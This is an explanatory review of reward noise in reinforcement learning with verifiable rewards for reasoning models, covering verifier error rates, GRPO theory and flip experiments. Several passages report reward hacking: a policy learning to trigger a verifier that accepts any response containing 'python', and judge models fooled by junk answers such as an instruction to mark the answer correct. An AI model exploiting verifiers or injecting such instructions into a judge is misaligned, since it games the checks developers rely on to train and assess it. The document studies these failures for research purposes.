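# Reward accuracy and reward noise in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

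## What is the reward in reasoning training, and how can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes attempts like the ones marked right more probable. AI developers use RLVR mainly to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The program makes marking mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much they matter. Most of their evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small and mid-sized open models working on mathematics and code.

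The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced this second model with a checking function. Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which trained a model on automatic rewards alone, with no human solutions to copy. The model's score on the 2024 problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned reward model because it had seen learned ones lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

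### One step of training

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is 12. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It generates several complete answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning, and each of these is called a rollout. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step. A verifier then gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 or 0. For mathematics, the verifier is typically a short program that finds the final answer, standardizes the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. For code, it runs the model's program against a set of unit tests. When neither method works, another language model acts as judge. Finally, the update adjusts the policy's parameters based on the rewards.

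Most of the experiments use an update rule from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. With G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. All tokens in a rollout share the same number, so a muddled step in a solution that happens to end well gets the same push as the sound steps around it.

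Clipping limits how much a single update can change the probability of any one token. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Now suppose that two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. (The standard deviation here divides by eight, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); software that divides by seven gets advantages about 6% smaller.) If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the six wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. All three rewarded answers now get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer it would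 have discouraged, and the advantage of the two correct answers falls by about a quarter even though their rewards are unchanged.

Rejecting a correct answer also does damage. If the verifier accepts only one of the two correct answers, that one gets +2.65, while the other gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages large on problems where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If the policy cannot yet solve a problem and just one of its eight wrong answers is accepted, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the group contains no correct answer to reinforce instead. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

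### How to measure a verifier's errors

A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is the lack of a reward for a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false negative in which a model answers 12/36 and the checker does not recognise this as equal to the reference answer, 1/3. "Correct" here refers only to the final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that this definition is a choice, and that a developer who wants valid reasoning should also count a right answer from faulty steps as a false positive.

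Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose reward agrees with their true correctness. In the example with one wrongly accepted answer, it is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. This measure can be misleading because it depends on how often the policy is right. On problems that the policy solves 5% of the time, a broken verifier that rejects every answer has a reward accuracy of 95%.

Youden's J, the rate at which a verifier rewards correct answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones, does not have this weakness. The broken verifier has a J of 0 − 0 = 0, and the verifier in the example has a J of 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that ignores correctness, and −1 for one that rewards exactly the wrong answers. The theory of training under random errors relies on J and makes little use of accuracy.

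### Five kinds of bad reward

The two error rates don't show whether errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random errors as those that depend only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic errors as those that depend on the question or on some feature of the answer. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so its rate can change during training, while the rate of a random error stays the same. Five kinds of bad reward recur in the experiments and are worth distinguishing.

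*Random flips* reverse some verdicts by chance. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues start from correct rewards, then reward 10% of the wrong answers and withhold the reward from 20% of the correct ones. J is still 0.7, and most of the signal remains.

Flipping each verdict with a probability of one half produces a *random reward*, a coin toss for each rollout that doesn't depend on the answer. About half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones get a reward, so J is zero.

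A *wrong label* is an error in the answer key. The checker works correctly but compares answers against an incorrect reference, so it rewards one particular wrong answer and rejects the right one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) took its wrong labels from a model's own failed attempts at the problems. Such labels are more harmful than they look because they tend to match mistakes the policy is already likely to make.

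Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, replacing the reference answer with a whole number drawn between 1 and 1,000. Almost no answer matches such a label, so nearly every rollout gets zero, even if it is correct, and a group of zeros produces no update. When a rollout does match, its answer is almost certainly wrong, and if it is the only match in a group of 16, the size Zhu and Kang used, its advantage is +3.87. Random labels differ from random rewards because a coin toss gives nearly every group a mix of rewards and favours wrong answers no more than right ones.

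A *format reward* depends on how a response is presented. Zhu and Kang rewarded any response containing the LaTeX command that draws a box around the final answer, regardless of what was in the box. DeepSeek added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight, but the experiments on bad rewards use the format reward alone. If correct and wrong answers are boxed equally often, the format reward's J is zero.

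The fifth kind is the *exploitable false positive*, a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and used a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number at the end. The J of such a verifier can fall during training from close to 1, when hardly any response contains the word, to close to 0, when nearly all do. Measurements taken at the start would therefore give little warning of the problem.

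Researchers call a reward *spurious* when it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Examples include random rewards, format rewards and rewards based on wrong labels.

The errors of real verifiers don't fit neatly into these categories, but they look more systematic than random. Gupta and Joshi cite one measurement in which a rule checker's failures within a group of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53, though part of that may come from problems that are hard for all eight.

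### Error rates of real verifiers

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 model answers from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to judge which were correct; its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. On answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers accepted by three common checkers were correct. But the checkers accepted only about 86% of the correct answers on average, 78% on a harder dataset and less than 60% in general science. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which is a problem for training such models. The 99% is a share of accepted answers, so it makes a checker look more accurate when most answers are correct to begin with. If 80% are correct, these figures still allow the checker to accept around 3% of the wrong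 ones.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the study behind *TinyV* (2025), a small model that rechecks rejected answers, audited 226,000 rejections and found that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. Some later papers quote this as a false-negative rate, but that rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected. For example, if a checker accepts half of all answers, all of those are correct, and 38.5% of the answers it rejects are also correct, its false-negative rate is about 28%.

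Many checker errors come from string handling. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran the results through four widely used checkers. The worst accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the best 95.2%. Two of the checkers were the same software library under different settings, and they disagreed on about half of all cases. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. These percentages show where checkers are weak, but they do not predict how often checkers fail in training, because models do not produce such rewrites in the proportions Xin tested.

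Xin also found that one of the four rule checkers accepted some wrong answers, an exception to the rule that such checkers err only by rejecting correct ones. It allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand between the answer and the reference. This is harmless for small numbers, but when the reference was 10,000 or more, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one.

Unit tests tend to err in the opposite direction, because a program can pass a thin set of tests and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, cut models' measured success by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled. The direction of the error also depends on who writes the tests. When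 language models wrote them for repair tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

Generative judges, language models that write out some reasoning and then a verdict, err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey has three measurements that give both error rates, and J follows by subtraction:

| Verifier | Answers tested | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
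|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 benchmark | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Judging language model | MATH-500 benchmark | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The last row comes from different data and is not directly comparable with the other two, but it shows a clear exception, a learned verifier that rewards too few answers.

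Judges can also accept junk answers, a weakness that tests on ordinary answers do not reveal. Huang and colleagues tested a range of models on 13 types of junk, including a lone opening bracket, gibberish and an instruction to mark the answer correct. One small mathematics model accepted 44% of the empty symbols and 78% of the fake explanations. The exception was xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its two versions accepted no more than about 1% of any of the main types of junk. Huang and colleagues suspect that attackers can influence a verifier's verdict through its written reasoning. This is plausible, but xVerify was also trained differently from the other verifiers.

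Size alone doesn't determine how easily a judge model is fooled, and measurements of the same model conflict. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B to 66.8% on average. Huang and colleagues found that their junk answers fooled the same model only 1.2% of the time on average. The two teams used different junk answers and test sets, and the large gap between their results suggests that a judge's error rate depends on more than the model.

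Another reason to treat these figures as provisional is that nearly all of them were measured on fixed collections of answers. In training, the answers come from a policy that changes at every step towards whatever the verifier rewards.

### Benchmarks and metrics

Studies of bad rewards mostly measure success on mathematics benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style problems. AMC and AIME contain problems from two US contests for school students, the American Mathematics Competitions and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is open to the best AMC entrants. AIME 2024 means the problems from that year's contest. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Many teams average over repeated attempts to make the score more stable, and Huang and colleagues use 32 attempts per problem on AIME and AMC.

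The year also matters because of contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in a model's earlier training data. Zhu and Kang include AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 because those problems appeared after the last update to their starting model. That model belongs to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, as do most of the models in this literature. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

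Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for a problem, Cai and colleagues draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains a correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 76.7%. The gap between the two tells the researcher something. Training can raise pass@1 merely by making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve now and then, whereas a rise in pass@k at large k suggests that it can solve problems it could not solve before.

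Benchmarks are run after training or at intervals during it. To track training between those runs, some teams also record the oracle reward, which is the reward a perfect verifier would have given the same rollouts. Egashira and colleagues can compute it exactly because their task is arithmetic, while Huang and colleagues approximate it with GPT-4o. If the verifier's reward rises but the oracle reward does not, the policy is exploiting the verifier.

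### A disagreement in the evidence

Studies of bad rewards have reached conclusions that seem contradictory. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B started below 5% on MATH-500 and reached 72.0% after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips. Another team concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough. But Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, after wrong labels left their model 8 to 10 points behind one trained on clean data. A policy trained with a verifier that accepted the word "python" ended up solving 0.6% of its sums, instead of the 85.6% it would otherwise have solved. Yet a model trained on random rewards gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict arises because the teams studied different kinds of error. They don't claim that this explains the gain from random rewards,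 whose cause they leave open.

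## What should happen in theory when rewards are wrong at random?

Random errors are the easiest to analyse because their probability depends only on whether an answer is correct. The verifier's false-positive rate, ρ₊, and false-negative rate, ρ₋, are then enough to work out which way training pushes the policy, and how hard. The main result is that training should still move towards correct answers, only more slowly, as long as the verifier rewards them more often than wrong ones. This result depends on several assumptions that may not hold in real training.

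### From error rates to advantages

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives. A wrong answer's expected reward is ρ₊ and a correct answer's is 1 − ρ₋. The difference between them, 1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊, is Youden's J, so a single formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*$$

On average, every answer earns ρ₊ whatever its quality, and a correct answer earns an extra J.

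GRPO next subtracts the group mean. If the policy answers correctly with probability s, the mean reward of a large group is ρ₊ + Js. Subtracting it leaves, on average, J(1 − s) for a correct answer and −Js for a wrong one. The constant ρ₊ cancels, and the gap between the two is J. So a verifier that rewards 30% of wrong answers at random shrinks this gap, but doesn't by itself cause GRPO to reinforce wrong answers on average.

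The last step divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Each reward is 0 or 1, so σ depends only on the mean reward q = ρ₊ + Js:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

If 25% of the policy's answers are correct and the verifier is perfect, σ is 0.433 and the gap is 2.31, the same as the distance between +1.73 and −0.58 in the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight. If 40% of the verdicts are then flipped at random, J falls to 0.2, the mean reward rises to 0.45, σ rises to 0.497, and the gap shrinks to 0.40. The gap is now less than a fifth of its original size, but it still favours correct answers. These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, come from the formulas and not from training runs.

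Dividing by σ also keeps the typical advantage about the same size however noisy the rewards are. With a noisy verifier, training steps therefore stay just as large, but a smaller part of each step points in the right direction.

Research on incorrect rewards predates RLVR. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) cites two examples. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues modelled corrupted rewards as a problem in which the agent cannot fully observe its situation, and identified conditions under which it can still find the best behaviour. In 2020, Wang, Liu and Li proposed reward estimators that remain reliable when rewards are perturbed.

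If the two error rates are known, the formula for the expected reward suggests a correction, which Cai and colleagues use. Subtracting ρ₊ from each reward and dividing by J gives the true reward on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that standard GRPO undoes this correction, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the normalized advantages. They therefore also replace σ with an estimate of the standard deviation without noise. Even then, the correction only restores the average. When J = 0.2, it makes the random part of each reward five times larger.

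### Speed and end point

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the gap J/σ to describe a whole training run. They consider one problem at a time and sort the policy's answers into correct and wrong. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and suppose the policy sets p through a single score, or logit, which can take any value. The expected change in the score is proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap, because an update has nothing to compare unless both kinds of answer occur. Converting the change in score into a change in p brings in another factor of p(1 − p), because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a change in the score. The result is

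$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. A fuller version, with many distinct correct and wrong answers, multiplies the right-hand side by a positive factor. This changes the speed but not the direction.

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as both kinds of answer occur, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the policy learns, but if J is negative, p rises until wrong answers dominate and the policy loses whatever ability it had. At J = 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall, but the policy still changes a little because each group is a small random sample of answers. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a population. They advise developers to estimate J early, since more computing power cannot make a run succeed when J is zero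 or negative.

When J is positive, noise changes how fast p falls, but p can still settle only at 0. The paper's phrase for this is "rate, not fate". A policy trained with J = 0.3 should eventually reach the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect verifier.

Training can take much longer with noisy rewards, though. Rad and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. El Mansouri and colleagues derive that noise multiplies the expected gradient by exactly J times the ratio of the clean σ to the noisy σ. With equal rates of false positives and false negatives, this gives the factor of two only when half of the answers are correct. As accuracy rises, the clean σ shrinks towards zero while the noisy σ does not, so the noisy run falls further behind. For example, if the false positive and false negative rates are both 25%, J is 0.5, and the equation implies that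 reducing the probability of a wrong answer from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with clean rewards. Reducing it from 50% to 1% takes 4.9 times as long.

With a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a worse model. The claim about the end point is also hard to test. Rad and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,410 steps, when models trained with cleaner verifiers were still more accurate, and they don't say where the curves would have ended.

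If the policy never produces a correct answer (p = 1), the factor (1 − p)² in the equation is zero and p stays at 1, even with a perfect verifier. A policy that starts close to p = 1 can improve, but slowly. With clean rewards, p falls about 127 times more slowly when 1% of answers are correct than when half are. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer that never appears among the sampled rollouts effectively has zero probability.

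Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen lines of reasoning a model already has but cannot reliably add new ones. They connect this with evidence that training mainly raises pass@1, while pass@k at large k can fall. The conclusion is less certain than the mathematics behind it because their model treats every problem separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all problems, so practice on one might make the first correct answer to another more likely.

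### False positives against false negatives

Two verifiers with the same J can train a policy at different speeds, because σ depends on which errors they make. Suppose that 5% of the policy's answers are correct and J is 0.7. If all the errors are false positives, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.335 and the gap is 1.48. If they are all false negatives, the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers, the mean reward is 0.035 and the gap is 3.81. When 95% of answers are correct, the two gaps swap, and at 50% they are equal.

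When the policy is weak, few answers are rewarded, and GRPO gives each one a large advantage. With false negatives, the rewarded answers are still rare and correct, whereas false positives mix them with many rewarded wrong answers. When the policy is strong, few answers are wrong, so false positives have little effect. False negatives still withhold rewards from correct answers, so unrewarded answers are no longer rare or reliably wrong.

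The formula exaggerates this difference for groups of realistic size. In a group of eight, a lone rewarded answer cannot have an advantage above 2.65, and many groups contain no reward and produce no update. Averaged over all groups of eight when 5% of answers are correct, the gap is 1.77 with false negatives and 1.35 with false positives. False negatives still do less harm than false positives to a weak policy, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.6.

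The same asymmetry appears in the last stage of training, when nearly all answers are correct. Rad and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if the verifier makes any false negatives, and in proportion to 1/t² if it makes none. The faster rate holds however many false positives there are, provided that J is positive. At that rate, ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

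In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false negatives did less harm than false positives. At J = 0.3, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives, averaged over five runs each. They present this as support for their decay rates, but those rates favour false positives. The result fits the early stage better. The model started at about 12.8%, where the large-group formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Even with a perfect verifier it reached only 20.8%, so none of these runs came near the stage that the decay rates describe.

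*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a second comparison, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. False positives again did more damage, but the theory explains this result less well because benchmark accuracy was close to 50%, where the two kinds of error should do equal damage. The training problems may have been harder than the benchmarks, or false positives may do harm that the formula leaves out.

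The asymmetry in the expected gap comes entirely from dividing by σ. El Mansouri and colleagues show that in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, noise multiplies the expected gradient by exactly J, regardless of which errors produced that value of J.

### Flipping a whole group

So far each rollout has had its own chance of a wrong verdict. Plesner and colleagues also studied noise that reverses all the rewards in a group together. If every reward r becomes 1 − r, the group mean m becomes 1 − m, and each reward's distance from the mean changes from r − m to −(r − m). The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability π, the expected advantage is

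$$(1-\pi)A + \pi(-A) = (1-2\pi)A$$

At π = 0.1, 80% of the expected signal remains, and at π = 0.4, 20% remains. Its direction stays right as long as π is below one half. However, the factor 1 − 2π is an average over groups. At π = 0.4, six groups in ten push the policy in the right direction at full strength, and the other four push it equally hard in the wrong direction.

Flipping each rollout's reward separately with the same probability also gives J = 1 − 2π, and each answer has the same expected reward as under whole-group flips. But the advantages behave differently because GRPO normalizes rewards after the flips. Whole-group noise either preserves the ranking of the answers or exactly reverses it. Separate flips can give different rewards to two correct answers or to two wrong ones, and these differences have nothing to do with quality.

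Whole-group flips and separate flips differ most on problems the policy cannot solve. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a whole-group flip turns eight zeros into eight ones, so all the advantages remain zero and the policy gets no update. If each verdict flips separately with a probability of 10%, at least one wrong answer gets a reward in 57% of such groups, and the update reinforces it. Over many groups these updates cancel out on average, but each one moves the policy towards an arbitrary wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues did see smaller losses from whole-group flips than from separate ones at the same 10% rate, although most of their comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

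Whole-group noise also removes the asymmetry between false positives and false negatives. In another version of the experiment, Plesner and colleagues decided randomly and independently, for each group, whether to reject all the correct answers and whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these errors occurs, all the rewards in the group become equal and the group provides no training signal. If both occur, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so this design can't be used to tell which kind of error is worse.

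Plesner and colleagues stress that the identity is specific to their noise rule, which reverses every verdict on a problem at once. A verifier that behaved this way would be unusual. The identity also did not hold exactly in their training runs, because they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for any response without a code block, and the noise did not affect this penalty. Even at π = 0.5, where the formula gives no signal, the policy could still learn to format its answers.

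### Where the assumptions break

The formulas assume that the verifier draws a new error each time it checks an answer, but a real test suite repeats its errors. If it misses a bug, it accepts the same buggy program every time the policy writes it, and the program earns as much reward as a correct one. In Rad and colleagues' fuller model, the answer with the highest starting probability displaces the others that earn equal reward. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are the correct program, 30% are a single wrong program that passes the tests, and 60% are programs that fail them. J starts at 0.67, well above zero, yet the theory predicts that the wrong program will take over. "Rate, not fate" therefore fails here, even though the policy has not learned any new way to pass the tests.

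Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for this effect with tests that developers really use. He trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred automatically generated ones. If the errors were random, rewards for wrong programs should have become rarer as the policy improved. With the original tests, their share stayed flat over 400 steps in two models and declined in the third. The independence assumption looks wrong for these tests, but the harm was small. The main model did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks when trained with the generated tests, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. Longer runs could give different results.

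A second assumption is that the error rates stay fixed. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change over time, but then a positive J at the start does not guarantee that training ends well. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. If it also rejected more than 17% of the stronger model's correct answers, J would be negative. A policy could therefore improve enough during training to make its own verifier's J negative.

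Error rates also differ between problems. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Since the equation applies to each problem separately, a positive average J can hide problems where J is negative. For example, a verifier with J = 1 on 90% of problems and J = −1 on the other 10% has an average J of 0.8. The theory predicts perfect accuracy on the first group and total failure on the second, not just slower learning.

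The end point also changes if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference copy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, the final success rate is strictly lower with noisy rewards than with clean ones, however long training lasts. This is compatible with "rate, not fate", because Rad and colleagues reach a similar result when they add the penalty to their own equation. Even a weak push towards correct answers eventually prevails if nothing opposes it, but the penalty pulls the other way, and a weaker push is balanced at a lower success rate.

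How much accuracy is lost depends on β, the strength of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for the success rate after each round of training, assuming that each round finds the best possible policy under the penalty. For a model that starts at 25% and trains with 40% random flips, the formula gives a final success rate of 43% when β is 0.5, 95% when it is 0.1 and over 99.9% when it is 0.04. With clean rewards, the rate ends close to 100% in all three cases. A "strictly lower" success rate can therefore be much lower, or lower by too little to measure. When J is negative, the penalty also keeps the policy from failing completely, though its accuracy still ends below where it started.

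Clipping is the hardest of these complications to dismiss. Rad and colleagues calculate that it has no effect on the main term of their equation if each update is small and uses fresh rollouts. Plesner and colleagues are more cautious, because clipping treats gains and losses differently. In their runs, a rewarded answer stopped pushing a token's probability up once it had risen by 28%, while an unrewarded one stopped pushing it down once it had fallen by 20%. Reversing the sign of an advantage therefore doesn't exactly reverse the update, and 1 − 2π no longer gives the size of the average step. When J is well above zero, this is probably a small correction to the main term. At J = 0 the main term is zero, which leaves only the effects of clipping and of chance in sampling.

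## How much random error can training absorb in practice?

As long as Youden's J is positive, random errors should slow training but not misdirect it. To measure the effect in runs of ordinary length, several teams deliberately reversed some of a reliable verifier's verdicts. The resulting loss of accuracy ranged from almost none to more than 30 percentage points.

### Flipping whole questions

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem and a rule-based checker that read the boxed answer in each response. For each question, they decided at random whether to reverse the rewards for all four rollouts. They tested flip rates from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points.

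The model peaked at 75.85% on MATH-500 with no flips and at 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. Lower flip rates made little difference to the final score or the speed of learning. At 50%, where the reward no longer depends on correctness, training collapsed. The pattern was similar but less steady on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There, the run with 20% flips peaked higher than the run with no flips, which suggests that small gaps between these runs may be due to chance.

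According to Gupta and Joshi, the model initially scored 4.82% on MATH-500. If it did equally badly on the training problems, then at a flip rate of 40%, about 93% of the answers rewarded at the start of training were wrong. It could still learn because a correct answer was more likely to be rewarded (60%) than a wrong one (40%).

Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, instead of the group's mean reward. When every answer to a question is wrong and a flip rewards them all, GRPO makes no update, but PPO can reinforce the wrong answers. The model's tolerance therefore doesn't depend on GRPO discarding groups with equal rewards.

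The result also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B was about as robust as the 7B model, but Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues found that Llama did poorly even with clean rewards, and they limit their robustness claim to models that already reason well.

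### How much of the gain is answer format?

A rise from 4.82% to 75.85% in 150 steps is too large and too fast to come mostly from learning new mathematics. The checker credited a correct solution only if it found the answer in the box, so a model that could solve many of the problems but formatted its answers wrongly would also have started with a very low score. A run that rewarded only putting an answer in the box would show how much of the gain came from format. The main experiments include no such run, but they include one with a reward that does not depend on the answer.

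For this reward, Lv and colleagues collected 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", that were common in the responses of the model trained on clean rewards. Each phrase added 0.025 to the reward, up to a total of 1, and a penalty discouraged repetition. The model trained on this reward peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Its score later fell because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

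So about 65 of the 71 points gained with clean rewards were also available without checking any answers. If the model can reach 70.21% without a correctness check, the check added 5.6 points, and flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions removed 3.8 of them. By this measure, the noise removed two thirds of the check's contribution but only 5% of the total gain.

This calculation is rough because it compares peak scores and because the phrases came from a model trained on correct rewards, so they may carry some information about what works. The phrase reward may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its presentation. Lv and colleagues favour this second explanation, arguing that a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning and that training mostly brings out abilities the model acquired earlier. Both explanations imply that most of the gain needed little information about correctness,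 so it would be hard to destroy by flipping verdicts.

Tolerance was lower when the errors came from a trained reward model. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests with reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate. GPT-4o compared the policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model, but 25 points over the one trained with the 65% model. Adding the phrase reward to low scores from the 65% model reduced the 25-point gap to 8 points.

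If the errors were balanced, 65% accuracy would mean a J of 0.3, which is higher than the 0.2 at which noise did little harm in mathematics. But a reward model's errors are not random flips. The weakest model also gave most responses scores close to 0.5, so the scores of good and bad responses differed less, even when it ranked them correctly.

### Flipping test results in code

Plesner and colleagues compared several ways of flipping the same share of verdicts. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark and evaluated them on another 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. The team used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

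The experiment compared four ways of reversing test results, each at a flip rate of 10%: one test result for one rollout, all the results for one rollout, one test's results for the whole group, or all the results for the whole group. All four methods give a program the same expected reward. The table shows the best score during training, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
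|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0% (4) | 90.5% (3) |
| Every result for the whole group | 89.1% (6) | 90.0% (3) |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3% (2) | 89.1% (1) |
| All results for one rollout | 86.4% (2) | 86.6% (1) |
| One test result for one rollout | 85.4% (2) | 87.5% (1) |

Flips applied to the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flips applied to single rollouts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. This contradicts Lv and colleagues, who flipped whole questions because they expected separate flips to slow learning slightly and barely affect the final score. The pattern held for both models, though with few runs.

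The team then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Each score below is the average of two evaluations at fixed steps late in training, to avoid selecting each run's best result.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0% | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 88.2% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
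| 20% | 4 | 88.4% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
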